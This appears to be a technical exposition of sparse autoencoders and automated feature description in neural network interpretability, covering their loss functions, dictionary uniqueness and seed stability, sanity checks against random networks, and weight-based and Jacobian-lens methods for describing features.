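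Leakage scores also need careful interpretation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on how much more the predicted concepts revealed about the label than the true concepts did. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and a design that gives each concept a vector instead of a single number scored 0.098. The lowest score, 0.002, belonged to a design whose concepts leaked little because it predicts the label from the picture rather than from them.

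Some models have an open bypass, which lets the second part read unnamed features of the input alongside the named concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* describes this as a direct route for leakage, but also reports that closing it can substantially reduce accuracy. This is probably because the list of concepts leaves out information the task needs, which the network can supply only through unnamed features.

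## Finding unnamed features with sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept bottlenecks only cover concepts that somebody has listed in advance. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead produces a long list of numbered directions, which people then try to describe in words. For example, the direction that Anthropic called the Golden Gate Bridge feature was number 31,164,353 in a dictionary of 34 million for the model Claude 3 Sonnet.

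*Discover-then-Name* (2024) applies this order to CLIP, a model that places pictures and texts in the same space. The method trains an SAE on CLIP's activations without labels, then names each direction using CLIP's own vectors for a large vocabulary. It then builds a concept bottleneck model from the named directions.

### Rebuilding an activation from a few directions

An SAE receives an activation vector x and tries to output the same vector. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, write its two steps as

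f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first step, the encoder, turns the activation into a code, which has one number for each dictionary entry. The second, the decoder, multiplies each entry's direction (a column of W_dec) by its number in the code and adds up the results. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has dimensions, so good reconstruction alone would be too easy. The loss therefore has a second part:

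L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the numbers in the code, which the ReLU keeps nonnegative, and λ sets the weight of that sum.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and the dictionary has three entries, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. The activation is (−1, 1.73). The code (0, 2, 0) rebuilds it, apart from rounding, because 2 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (−1, 1.74). The code (1, 3, 1) gives exactly the same result:

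1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (−0.5, 0.87) + 1 × (−0.5, −0.87) = (−1, 1.74)

The three directions add up to zero, so raising every number in the code by the same amount doesn't change the reconstruction. Both codes therefore have the same reconstruction error, but the first has a smaller penalty because its numbers add up to 2 rather than 5. With λ = 0.1, the penalties are 0.2 and 0.5. An encoder whose weights are the same three directions produces the first code directly. Its weighted sums are about −1, 2 and −1, and the ReLU turns them into (0, 2, 0).

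Training also adjusts the directions. A dictionary with the entries (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) could rebuild every activation in the plane too, but it would need two entries for (−1, 1.73), with strengths 1 and 1.73, which add up to 2.73 instead of the original dictionary's 2. If most activations lie along the directions in one of the dictionaries, that dictionary will have the lower loss. Without the penalty, both would do equally well, just as the rotated networks gave the same answers.

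Sparsity selects the axes here. The method assumes that the network's features are sparse, in line with the superposition hypothesis, but training returns a dictionary even if this assumption is false.

Lengthening the directions and shrinking the codes to match would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so standard training keeps every direction at length 1. The penalty also makes the codes slightly too small. If *s* is the strength of the second entry in the example, the loss is (2 − s)² + 0.1s, which is smallest at s = 1.95 instead of 2.

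The TopK variant drops the penalty and simply limits how many entries can be active. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, give its encoder as

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

where TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the others to zero. With K = 1, the example again gives (0, 2, 0), now at full strength. But K is the same for a simple text as for a complicated one. BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the largest numbers across a whole batch of activations, so some can use more entries than others. JumpReLU instead learns a threshold for each entry. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian dolls, has to rebuild the activation several times, first with only a small group of entries and then with larger and larger groups that include it. This encourages the first entries to stay general.

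Many of the resulting features are easy to recognise. Early SAEs on a small language model had features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. Peng, Movva and colleagues list a feature for the Byzantine Empire that is active on English, French and Spanish passages, so it does not just track one string of letters. It is much harder to establish whether the network itself uses such features as units.

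### When a sparse dictionary is unique

If a network does build its activations from a sparse dictionary, somebody might still find a different dictionary that fits just as well. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that under certain assumptions this can't happen. They write the activation vector for an input x as

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

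Each aᵢ is a direction, and zᵢ(x) is the strength of feature *i*, which is never negative. They call these features atomic. The theorem assumes that:

- at most K of the M features are active on any input;
- the sum equals the activation exactly, for every possible input;
- no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out, so that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every list of strengths v with at most 2K entries that aren't zero (A is the table whose columns are the directions);
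- every set of K features occurs together on some inputs, and their strengths vary freely enough there.

The three directions in the earlier example meet the third condition for K = 1, because any two of them are clearly different. They fail it for K = 2, because all three add up to zero.

Suppose another dictionary has *m* entries, with at most *k* active at a time, and also describes every activation exactly and meets the third condition. By the theorem, it must be the same dictionary, apart from the order of its entries, in any of three cases: if m = M and k = K, if k < K, or if m < M and k < 2K. A smaller dictionary that meets these requirements can therefore exist only if it sometimes has at least 2K entries active at once.

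For example, suppose K = 1 and every activation lies along (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) or (0, 1). A smaller dictionary without (0.71, 0.71) can still rebuild every activation, but those along that direction now need two entries instead of one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg compare this to vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might invent one word for the pair, but would then need another word for "without the pavement" to describe a tree in a field.

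A computer proof checker has verified the theorem, so the doubts are about its assumptions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg say that the theorem does not prove that atomic features exist, and that such a strong conclusion could even count as evidence against the hypothesis. The fourth condition is particularly demanding because, with K = 64, every set of 64 features would have to occur together somewhere, even sets containing features that exclude each other, such as "has exactly one word" and "has more than a hundred words". Real SAEs also always leave some error, and the theorem doesn't rule out larger dictionaries, for instance one with extra entries for common pairs.

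A second theorem, called the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximately right. It assumes, among other things, that K is correct and that no feature always occurs with another. A dictionary with *m* entries then recovers a feature if its frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the *m* most common.

This guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², a dictionary with 4,096 entries is only guaranteed to recover on the order of √4,096 = 64 features. But the principle can still be tested, because it predicts that the most common features will reappear in every larger dictionary and in dictionaries trained on other texts.

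### How many features come back

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested this on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. They trained TopK SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 entries on about 90 million of these vectors. Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. Such a match is very unlikely to occur by chance, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions almost never reach even 0.1.

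In the dictionaries with 4,096 entries, 72.6% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model had a match in all five larger dictionaries. The shares were lower at other sizes. At 512 entries, they were 59.2% and 50.6%. At 32,768, they were 48.5% and 38.9%, even though a direction there needed a match in only two larger dictionaries.

To test the second prediction, they trained SAEs on different collections of text, such as one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across collections. Principal components, compared in the same way, matched in at most 15% of cases and typically in about 1%, so the similarity of the texts alone does not explain the SAEs' agreement. They also compared the two models' largest dictionaries by which texts activated each entry. About 11,000 of the 131,072 entries matched closely, including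 one for trade tariffs and one for milkvetch plants.

This is good evidence that SAEs pick up some structure that doesn't depend on a particular training set or dictionary size. The evidence comes from embedding models, though, which are designed to place texts according to their content. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suggest testing the theory on the residual stream next.

### Same activations, different dictionaries

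In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found more disagreement despite changing less. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of the same network, with the same texts in the same order, and varied only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Both SAEs received identical activations, so any difference came from the SAEs. When Hinton trained his family-tree network twice, by contrast, the network itself could have learned different features.

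They paired the entries of the two dictionaries one to one so as to make the average similarity as high as possible, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's. An entry counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For the small language model Pythia 160M, 42% of the entries were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with a larger dictionary, it was 30%. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg ran a similar check on the Gemini embeddings, using only the decoder's directions:

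| Model | Dictionary entries | Matched across seeds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-embedding-2 | 512 | 91.8% | Peng, Kleinberg and Garg |
| gemini-embedding-2 | 4,096 | 87.0% | Peng, Kleinberg and Garg |
| gemini-embedding-2 | 32,768 | 54.5% | Peng, Kleinberg and Garg |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% | Paulo and Belrose |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% | Paulo and Belrose |

The two studies use different matching rules, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but both found less agreement in larger dictionaries. Adding more seeds to the comparison increased the share of matched entries only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

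Many of the unshared entries were easy to interpret, although their interpretability scores were lower on average. One SAE had an entry for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of that entry scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. The closest available match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A single training run therefore misses features that another run would have found.

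ReLU SAEs with the sum penalty learned more of the same features across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity, and longer training also increased this overlap. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the latent space and not a complete list of the features a model truly uses.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a less discouraging result: across many models, layers and SAE designs, the stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features each had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms, such as particular strings of characters. Barez and colleagues likewise write that frequent features with a clear meaning are the ones that tend to survive a change of seed.

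According to Gerasimov and colleagues, however, a group of the unstable features covers roughly the same few dimensions in each run, so these features are not noise. The runs differ in how they divide those dimensions. Suppose part of the activations fills a plane evenly in all directions. One run may settle on the dictionary entries (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another on (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Sparsity gives no reason to prefer either pair, so the old problem of rotation also arises within the dictionary. Both runs recover the plane, but a name for any one of the four directions would apply to only one run.

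Matched features from different seeds can have similar directions but different effects when removed. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing each feature in a matched pair has the same effect. In the image model DINOv2, the share of matched pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. It is still unknown whether a feature that passes would also get the same name in both runs.

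Some researchers try to make the dictionaries more repeatable. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) proposes a penalty on the SAE's weights. Martin-Linares and Ling trained a series of Matryoshka SAEs with about 65,000 entries and after each run kept only the general features that contributed most to the model's next-token loss. After seven rounds, the last two had 197 selected features in common. That leaves far fewer features to interpret, but the overlap is partly a result of the method, because each round started with the previous round's selected encoder weights and kept them fixed.

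### Features that split and features with gaps

A larger dictionary often replaces a broad feature from a smaller one with several narrow features. Researchers call this feature splitting. Martin-Linares and Ling give the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. The number of features therefore depends partly on the chosen dictionary size.

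Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" along (1, 0) and "lion" along (0, 1), so the token "lion" has the activation (1, 1). A dictionary with these two entries needs both to rebuild that activation, at a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If the second entry is (0.71, 0.71) instead, it can rebuild the activation alone at strength 1.41, and the penalty is only 1.41. The entry for "starts with L" is then inactive on "lion", although it is active on other words that start with L. Its description would look correct to anyone who checked only the inputs that activate it, because the exceptions are not among them.

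*A is for Absorption* (2024) measures feature splitting and absorption using the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. It uses Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. A probe first uses only the most useful SAE feature for a letter, then the best two, and so on. If the second feature improves the score a lot, the letter's feature has split. In one SAE this happened for L but not for N. Both effects were more common in sparser SAEs, and absorption was also more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries.

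The arithmetic for "lion" also applies to any two properties that often occur together. If many of the red things in the data are triangles, one entry for "red triangle" gives a lower loss than separate entries for the colour and the shape. Training can therefore lead an SAE to combine properties that the network represents separately.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tested in two ways whether SAE dictionaries contain basic units. The first test moved entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some only replaced similar entries, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. The second test trained another SAE on the directions in an existing dictionary and found that many of them were combinations of simpler ones. The paper recommended choosing a dictionary size to suit the task or looking for basic units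 in some other way.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg think that splitting is a stage that larger dictionaries can outgrow. Suppose a model has features for *pet*, *dog* and *cat*. A dictionary with room for only one entry will learn roughly *pet*. With room for two, it does best with "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no entry is active for all pets. With room for three, it can have all three features. They found this pattern in the Gemini dictionaries for words that begin with *a*. The table gives the share of words on which the most general "a" feature was active:

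| Dictionary entries | Words in ab- | Words in ap- | Words in as- |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active entries as the largest one. Splitting may therefore come mainly from too strict a limit on active entries. Such a limit could also explain some features with mixed meanings. In the Gemini dictionary with 4,096 entries, one feature responded to the word "transform", to electrical transformers and to a question about the Transformers franchise. The largest dictionary had separate entries for these.

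This answers part of the objection by showing that a general feature can come back after it has split, at least in embedding models. It also suggests why the larger Gemma SAEs might have absorbed more. But the analysis treats the entries of the largest dictionary as stand-ins for the true features, so it can't show that those entries wouldn't split in a larger one. Matryoshka SAEs take a different approach to the problem, and Martin-Linares and Ling report that on Gemma-2-2B these SAEs have much less splitting and absorption than other designs.

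### A test with known features

All of these studies compare one dictionary with another, or with labels that people supplied. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations so that they would know every true feature. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding together an average of about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained four kinds of SAE and gave each the correct dictionary size and average number of active entries. Nobody knows either number for a real network.

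They measured the explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations, so 1 means a perfect reconstruction. They also measured each feature's recovery score, which is its cosine similarity with the closest dictionary entry.

In the first version, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for instance, had an entry with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible.

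The second version was more like real data. The most common features were active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about 3 in a million. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

These results show that a good reconstruction score is not enough to establish that a dictionary has found the true features. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, presumably many combinations of about 20 directions land near a given activation, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations well from the wrong ones. The bias towards common features is consistent with the recovery principle, which guarantees recovery of only the most frequent features. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in real text, but the pattern was similar on a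 separate benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active entries, the average similarity between true features and their closest entries was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three.

### Dictionaries that barely learn

Nobody has a list of true features for a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues instead asked how well an SAE would score if it could hardly learn. They trained ordinary SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions. The first froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values. The second froze the encoder's weights at theirs, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. The third, the "soft-frozen" version, let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random start stayed at 0.8 or more.

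The scores below are for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active entries on average. The probing score is the accuracy of a probe that uses only the best SAE feature for a concept, such as a person's profession. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether replacing some SAE features can change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, from France to Japan, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

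| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Interpretability scores measure how well a language model can tell from a feature's description which passages activate it, and guessing again gives 0.5. These scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. TopK had done very well on the artificial data but had no such advantage here, and its handicapped versions also stayed competitive.

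Korznikov and colleagues chose the 0.8 limit after watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of its training, the SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. The researchers suspect that much of SAEs' performance comes from selecting well among many nearly random directions.

The soft-frozen version does best overall, but its directions can still learn a good deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a learned component of 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 reduces the learned component to at most 0.31. Explained variance then fell to 0.691, but the probing and editing scores were still 0.637 and 0.681, so the freedom to learn explains only some of the result.

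The interpretability scores also need careful reading, because a feature's description depends on when the feature is active. The encoder determines this, and the soft-frozen version has a fully trained encoder. The random encoder is a fairer comparison, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. In 30 comparisons across layers, models and designs, the ordinary, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance every time, and they were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. But the gaps are much smaller than one would expect if high scores required the true features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual evaluations, not as a rejection of SAEs.

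### Known concepts and unknown ones

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) set aside whether the features are real and tested whether they are useful. It used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. According to Peng, Movva and colleagues, the study trained one classifier directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B and another on the SAE's codes for the same activations. The SAE classifier did not do better in any of the settings, including those with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. The result with few examples is perhaps the most disappointing, because a ready-made list of meaningful features should help most when there is little training data.

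A second 2025 comparison, by Wu and colleagues, used 500 concepts and Gemma-2-2B. Four simple methods, including a linear probe and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than the SAE. Instructing the model in the prompt to bring a concept into its answers worked better than raising the matching SAE feature, and so did further training on examples. Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded to results like these by lowering the priority of SAE research.

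Peng, Movva and colleagues think these comparisons test the wrong use of SAEs, because in each one somebody names the concept first. A probe can then learn from the original activations, which contain everything the SAE's reconstruction does and more, and a prompt can mention the concept. Neither method helps somebody who doesn't know which concept to ask about.

In some tasks, the goal is to find the relevant concept. For example, a researcher may want to know what makes people click on a headline. An SAE trained on headlines produces a list of candidates, such as protests, economic inequality or direct requests, and the researcher can check which are associated with more clicks. A concept can be familiar, like surprise, and still be "unknown" in the sense that the researcher didn't know it predicts clicks. Interpretability researchers have also used SAE-like methods to see which concepts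 a language model represents after it has written the first line of a poem.

The distinction fits the evidence well, and Martin-Linares and Ling also consider discovery without labels the clearest advantage of SAEs. But the two kinds of discovery differ in how much they depend on the particular dictionary. Anyone can test a hypothesis about headlines without the SAE, by having people label new headlines for surprise and counting the clicks. It therefore doesn't matter whether another seed would have produced the same feature, except that a single run may miss a good candidate. A claim about what a language model represents after the first line of a poem can't be checked independently from the text alone. It depends on whether the feature belongs to the model or only to one of the many dictionaries that fit its activations.

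## How a found feature is given a description

Training gives an SAE feature a direction and an index number, but no description of what it represents. An SAE can have millions of features, so researchers mostly use language models to write the descriptions, and usually to check them too.

### Examples, a description and a score

In the standard procedure, researchers run the network on a large collection of text and record how active the feature is at each token. They pick out passages where the feature is very active and mark the activating tokens. A person or a language model then reads these passages and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model, the scorer, predicts from the description alone where the feature is active. The closer its predictions are to the recorded activations, the higher the description's score.

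Suppose the four passages that activate a feature most strongly mention Paris, Rome, Madrid and Vienna, and the feature is active on the city's name each time. The descriptions "capital cities" and "European cities" both fit all four passages.

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the whole procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), where most of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2's neurons scored poorly. They scored each description by simulation, in which a scorer uses it to predict the neuron's activation on every token. The score depends on how well the predictions correlate with the real activations.

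For example, suppose the city feature's activations on the words "left Paris for Lyon" are 0, 8, 0 and 4. With the description "European cities", a scorer might predict 0, 10, 0 and 10, which has a correlation of 0.90 with the actual activations. With "capital cities", it might predict 0, 10, 0 and 0, for a correlation of 0.87. The scores are almost the same, even though the two descriptions disagree about Lyon.

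Simulation also takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced five other scoring techniques, along with an open-source pipeline for SAE features. Two of the techniques that take less compute, detection and fuzzing, are now common. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and picks out the ones that activate the feature. In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the right words in each passage are marked. For the city feature, the marked word in "flew to Paris on Monday" should be "Paris", not "Monday".

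Comparing the two scores can help show where a description is wrong. If most of the activating passages are about travel, the description "travel" would score well on detection but badly on fuzzing. Neither score would distinguish "European cities" from "capital cities", because random passages and words are too easy a test, as they were for the neuron described as "Colorado".

### Inputs that separate two descriptions

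To choose between the descriptions, someone has to look for cities that fit only one of them. Suppose the feature has these activations:

| | Capital | Not a capital |
|---|---|---|
| In Europe | Paris 8, Vienna 7 | Lyon 4, Milan 5 |
| Outside Europe | Nairobi 0, Tokyo 0 | Osaka 0, Chicago 0 |

Lyon and Nairobi are the useful cases, and both favour "European cities". All the top examples came from the upper left cell, so they could not have settled the question. Top examples generally have this weakness because they tend to combine everything that raises the activation with whatever usually accompanies it, and they don't show which of these properties are needed to activate the feature.

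The better description is still incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the feature is less active on Lyon than on Paris. The cities in the table also don't rule out the description "cities in the European Union". Testing the feature on London and Oslo would help check that alternative, but other descriptions would still be possible.

The philosopher Tim Räz, in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023), traces the problem to the difference between a concept's extension (the things that fall under it) and its meaning. Examples are a small part of the extension, and many meanings are compatible with them. In Räz's example, an image network may respond to "a shiny tube with horizontal bars" where a person sees a plane, and both descriptions fit the same region of the photograph.

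A picture of a shiny tube in a factory could distinguish these two descriptions. Räz recommends using artificial datasets for this purpose, together with a systematic combination of methods. But if two descriptions pick out the same things in every possible input, no example can distinguish them. Räz connects this to W. V. Quine's argument that what people point at never fully determines what their words refer to.

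Räz also criticises methods that choose from a fixed list of labels, such as Network Dissection, because even the best label on the list may describe the feature poorly. A language model can write any description, but the right one may still not be among those it generates.

The choice of text can create the same illusion. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues searched several collections of text for the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT. A neuron's top sentences in one collection often seemed to share a simple concept, but its top sentences in another collection seemed to share a different one. They attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's latent space and partly to each collection covering only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. In reports on diplomatic summits, for instance, nearly every European city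 would be a capital, so a neuron that responds to European cities could seem to respond only to capitals.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Jing Huang and colleagues applied a stricter standard to OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons. A neuron should be active on all the inputs that fit its description and on no others. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence scores had high error rates. A description can achieve a high correlation by covering the strongest activations, but this test also counts the inputs that the description wrongly includes or leaves out.

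### High scores for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether descriptions get better scores when the network has actually learned something. They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
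- a model with random weights throughout, drawn so that each table of weights had the same mean and variance as in the trained model;
- a model with random weights that kept the trained vectors for reading tokens in and for scoring them at the output;
- the original model before its first step of training;
- a control, which was the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's usual one, so that a word had a different vector every time it occurred.

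For each version they trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at several layers. Each SAE had 64 times as many entries as the layer has dimensions, with 32 active at a time. They drew 100 features at random from every SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write the descriptions and to score them, mainly by fuzzing. They measured the probability that the scorer rates a correct example above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

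In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three untrained or randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar. In small models, such as the one with 70 million parameters, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one, which agrees with an earlier result for single-layer transformers. Checks with other dictionary sizes, another sparsity level and ten times as much training text gave similar results.

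A random network can have describable features because it passes on differences between its inputs. A rare word such as "serendipitous" enters with the same vector every time. After several random layers, its activations may be unrecognisable to a person but still differ from those of other words in a consistent way. An SAE can find a direction for the word, and "the word *serendipitous*" then correctly describes that direction. The control's low scores fit this account, because the control has no consistent vectors for words and so has little to describe.

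Heap and colleagues propose two possible mechanisms. Random layers may preserve sparse structure already in the text, or they may amplify such structure or even create it. They show with small artificial examples that both are plausible but do not decide between them. They also cite earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. A useful concept in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way most words are.

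They had expected trained models to have more abstract features, so they also measured how closely each feature is tied to particular tokens. They took a feature's strongest examples and calculated the share pᵢ of its total activation that fell on each token *i* of the vocabulary. The entropy of these shares is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A feature active only on the token "the" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among four tokens has an entropy of 2.

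In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, so later features depended less on single tokens. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The description scores had missed this difference. Heap and colleagues acknowledge, however, that entropy does not directly measure abstractness. The control had high entropy throughout because its features responded to no token consistently. A feature is a good candidate for being abstract only if it has both high entropy and a description that scores well.

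A high score is evidence that the description predicts the feature's activations, but not that the network learned the feature. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing scores with those from randomised networks. Korznikov and colleagues instead used a trained model and restricted the SAE's dictionary, and they also found smaller gaps in such scores than one might expect. Average scores are especially uninformative here because many easy features for single words can hide the difference in the rest.

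### Describing a feature by its effects

All the descriptions so far are about what activates a feature. They can leave out what the feature does once it is active, as with the neuron in Llama that adds "John" to the residual stream.

Researchers can describe a feature's effect by listing the output tokens it makes more likely. At the end of its computation, a language model gives each token a score by taking the dot product of the residual stream with that token's output vector. Taking the dot product of the feature's direction with the same vector gives the amount the feature adds to that score. If the direction is (1, 0.5), and the output vectors are (2, 1) for "cold", (1.5, 1) for "ice" and (0, 1) for "Monday", the feature adds 2.5, 2 and 0.5 to their scores. "Promotes words about cold" would be a reasonable description, regardless of which inputs activate the feature. Yoav Gur-Arieh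 and colleagues (2025) added this kind of information to descriptions written by a language model.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe SAE features entirely from weights, with no texts and no language model. They treat each feature as two directions. The encoder's direction determines what the feature reads from the residual stream, and the decoder's direction determines what it writes back:

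input score of a token = encoder direction · the token's input vector

output score of a token = decoder direction · the token's output vector

The method also applies the model's usual rescaling before it calculates the output score. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the words with the highest output scores for one feature included "freezer", "ice" and "coldest". For another, they were "your" and its equivalents in Thai, Lithuanian and Korean. A third feature promoted "ex" in various spellings, which is easy to describe as a string of letters but not as a concept.

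Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if its top tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and if a few tokens stood out from the rest. When they used output scores, about 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed all three tests, averaged over the layers. These percentages depend heavily on the thresholds, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer.

The pattern across layers is more reliable because it changed little when the thresholds were moved. In the Gemma models, semantic features were common in the early and late layers and rarer in the middle. Measured by output scores, almost none of the features in Llama 3.1 8B's first layers were semantic, but more than half in the last were. Measured by input scores, many were semantic at the beginning and hardly any after the first third of the layers. Gemma uses the same vectors to read input tokens and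 to score possible output tokens, while Llama has separate sets. Someone who looked only at output tokens in Llama would therefore miss features that recognise incoming words.

Other features mainly affect how tokens draw on one another through attention. Such a feature can change which tokens a token attends to, or how strongly later tokens attend to it, without promoting any recognisable word, so a list of output tokens would not usefully describe the feature. Liu and Deng found features of this kind at every depth. Compared with zeroing comparable features, setting these to zero typically changed attention at least 43 times as much for features that affect which tokens a token attends to, and at least 9 times as much for those that affect how much attention it receives.

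*Circuit Insights* (2025) presents WeightLens, which also builds descriptions from weights. For features that don't depend on context, these descriptions are at least as good as those based on activations. Context-dependent features are harder to describe because their meaning lies in how several tokens combine.

### The Jacobian lens

Reading a direction through the output vectors works best near the end of the network. The usual method, called the logit lens, ignores the changes that later layers make to a vector before the model turns it into token scores. These changes can be large, so an early direction may come out as nonsense.

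In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers published a correction called the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measured how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the results over positions in 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

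Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and token *t*, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at token *t′*. The result is a matrix, J, that converts a vector h from layer ℓ into the form it would typically take at the end of the network. The model's output vectors then convert Jh into scores for words.

Suppose the output vector is (1, 0) for "grab" and (0, 1) for "rabbit", and an early activation h is (3, 0). The logit lens gives "grab" a score of 3 and "rabbit" a score of 0. But if the later layers usually turn a change along the first axis into an equal change along the second, then Jh = (0, 3), and the top word is "rabbit". J is averaged over many texts because a direction may have an unusual effect in a single text. Jh is meant to capture what an activation generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later.

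In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Midway through the copied sentence, the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven". In the last layers, it gave the next piece of the sentence. The calculation did not appear in the model's output. The same method can translate an SAE feature's direction into a short list of words.

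Each entry in these lists is a single token, so a concept that takes several tokens to write has no entry of its own in the basic version. The lists also lack grammar, so although "nine" and "seven" fit the calculation, a reader has to supply the connection between them. In roughly the first third of the layers, the words are mostly noise. Combining a small number of these word directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, so most of what the activations contain is outside the lens's vocabulary.

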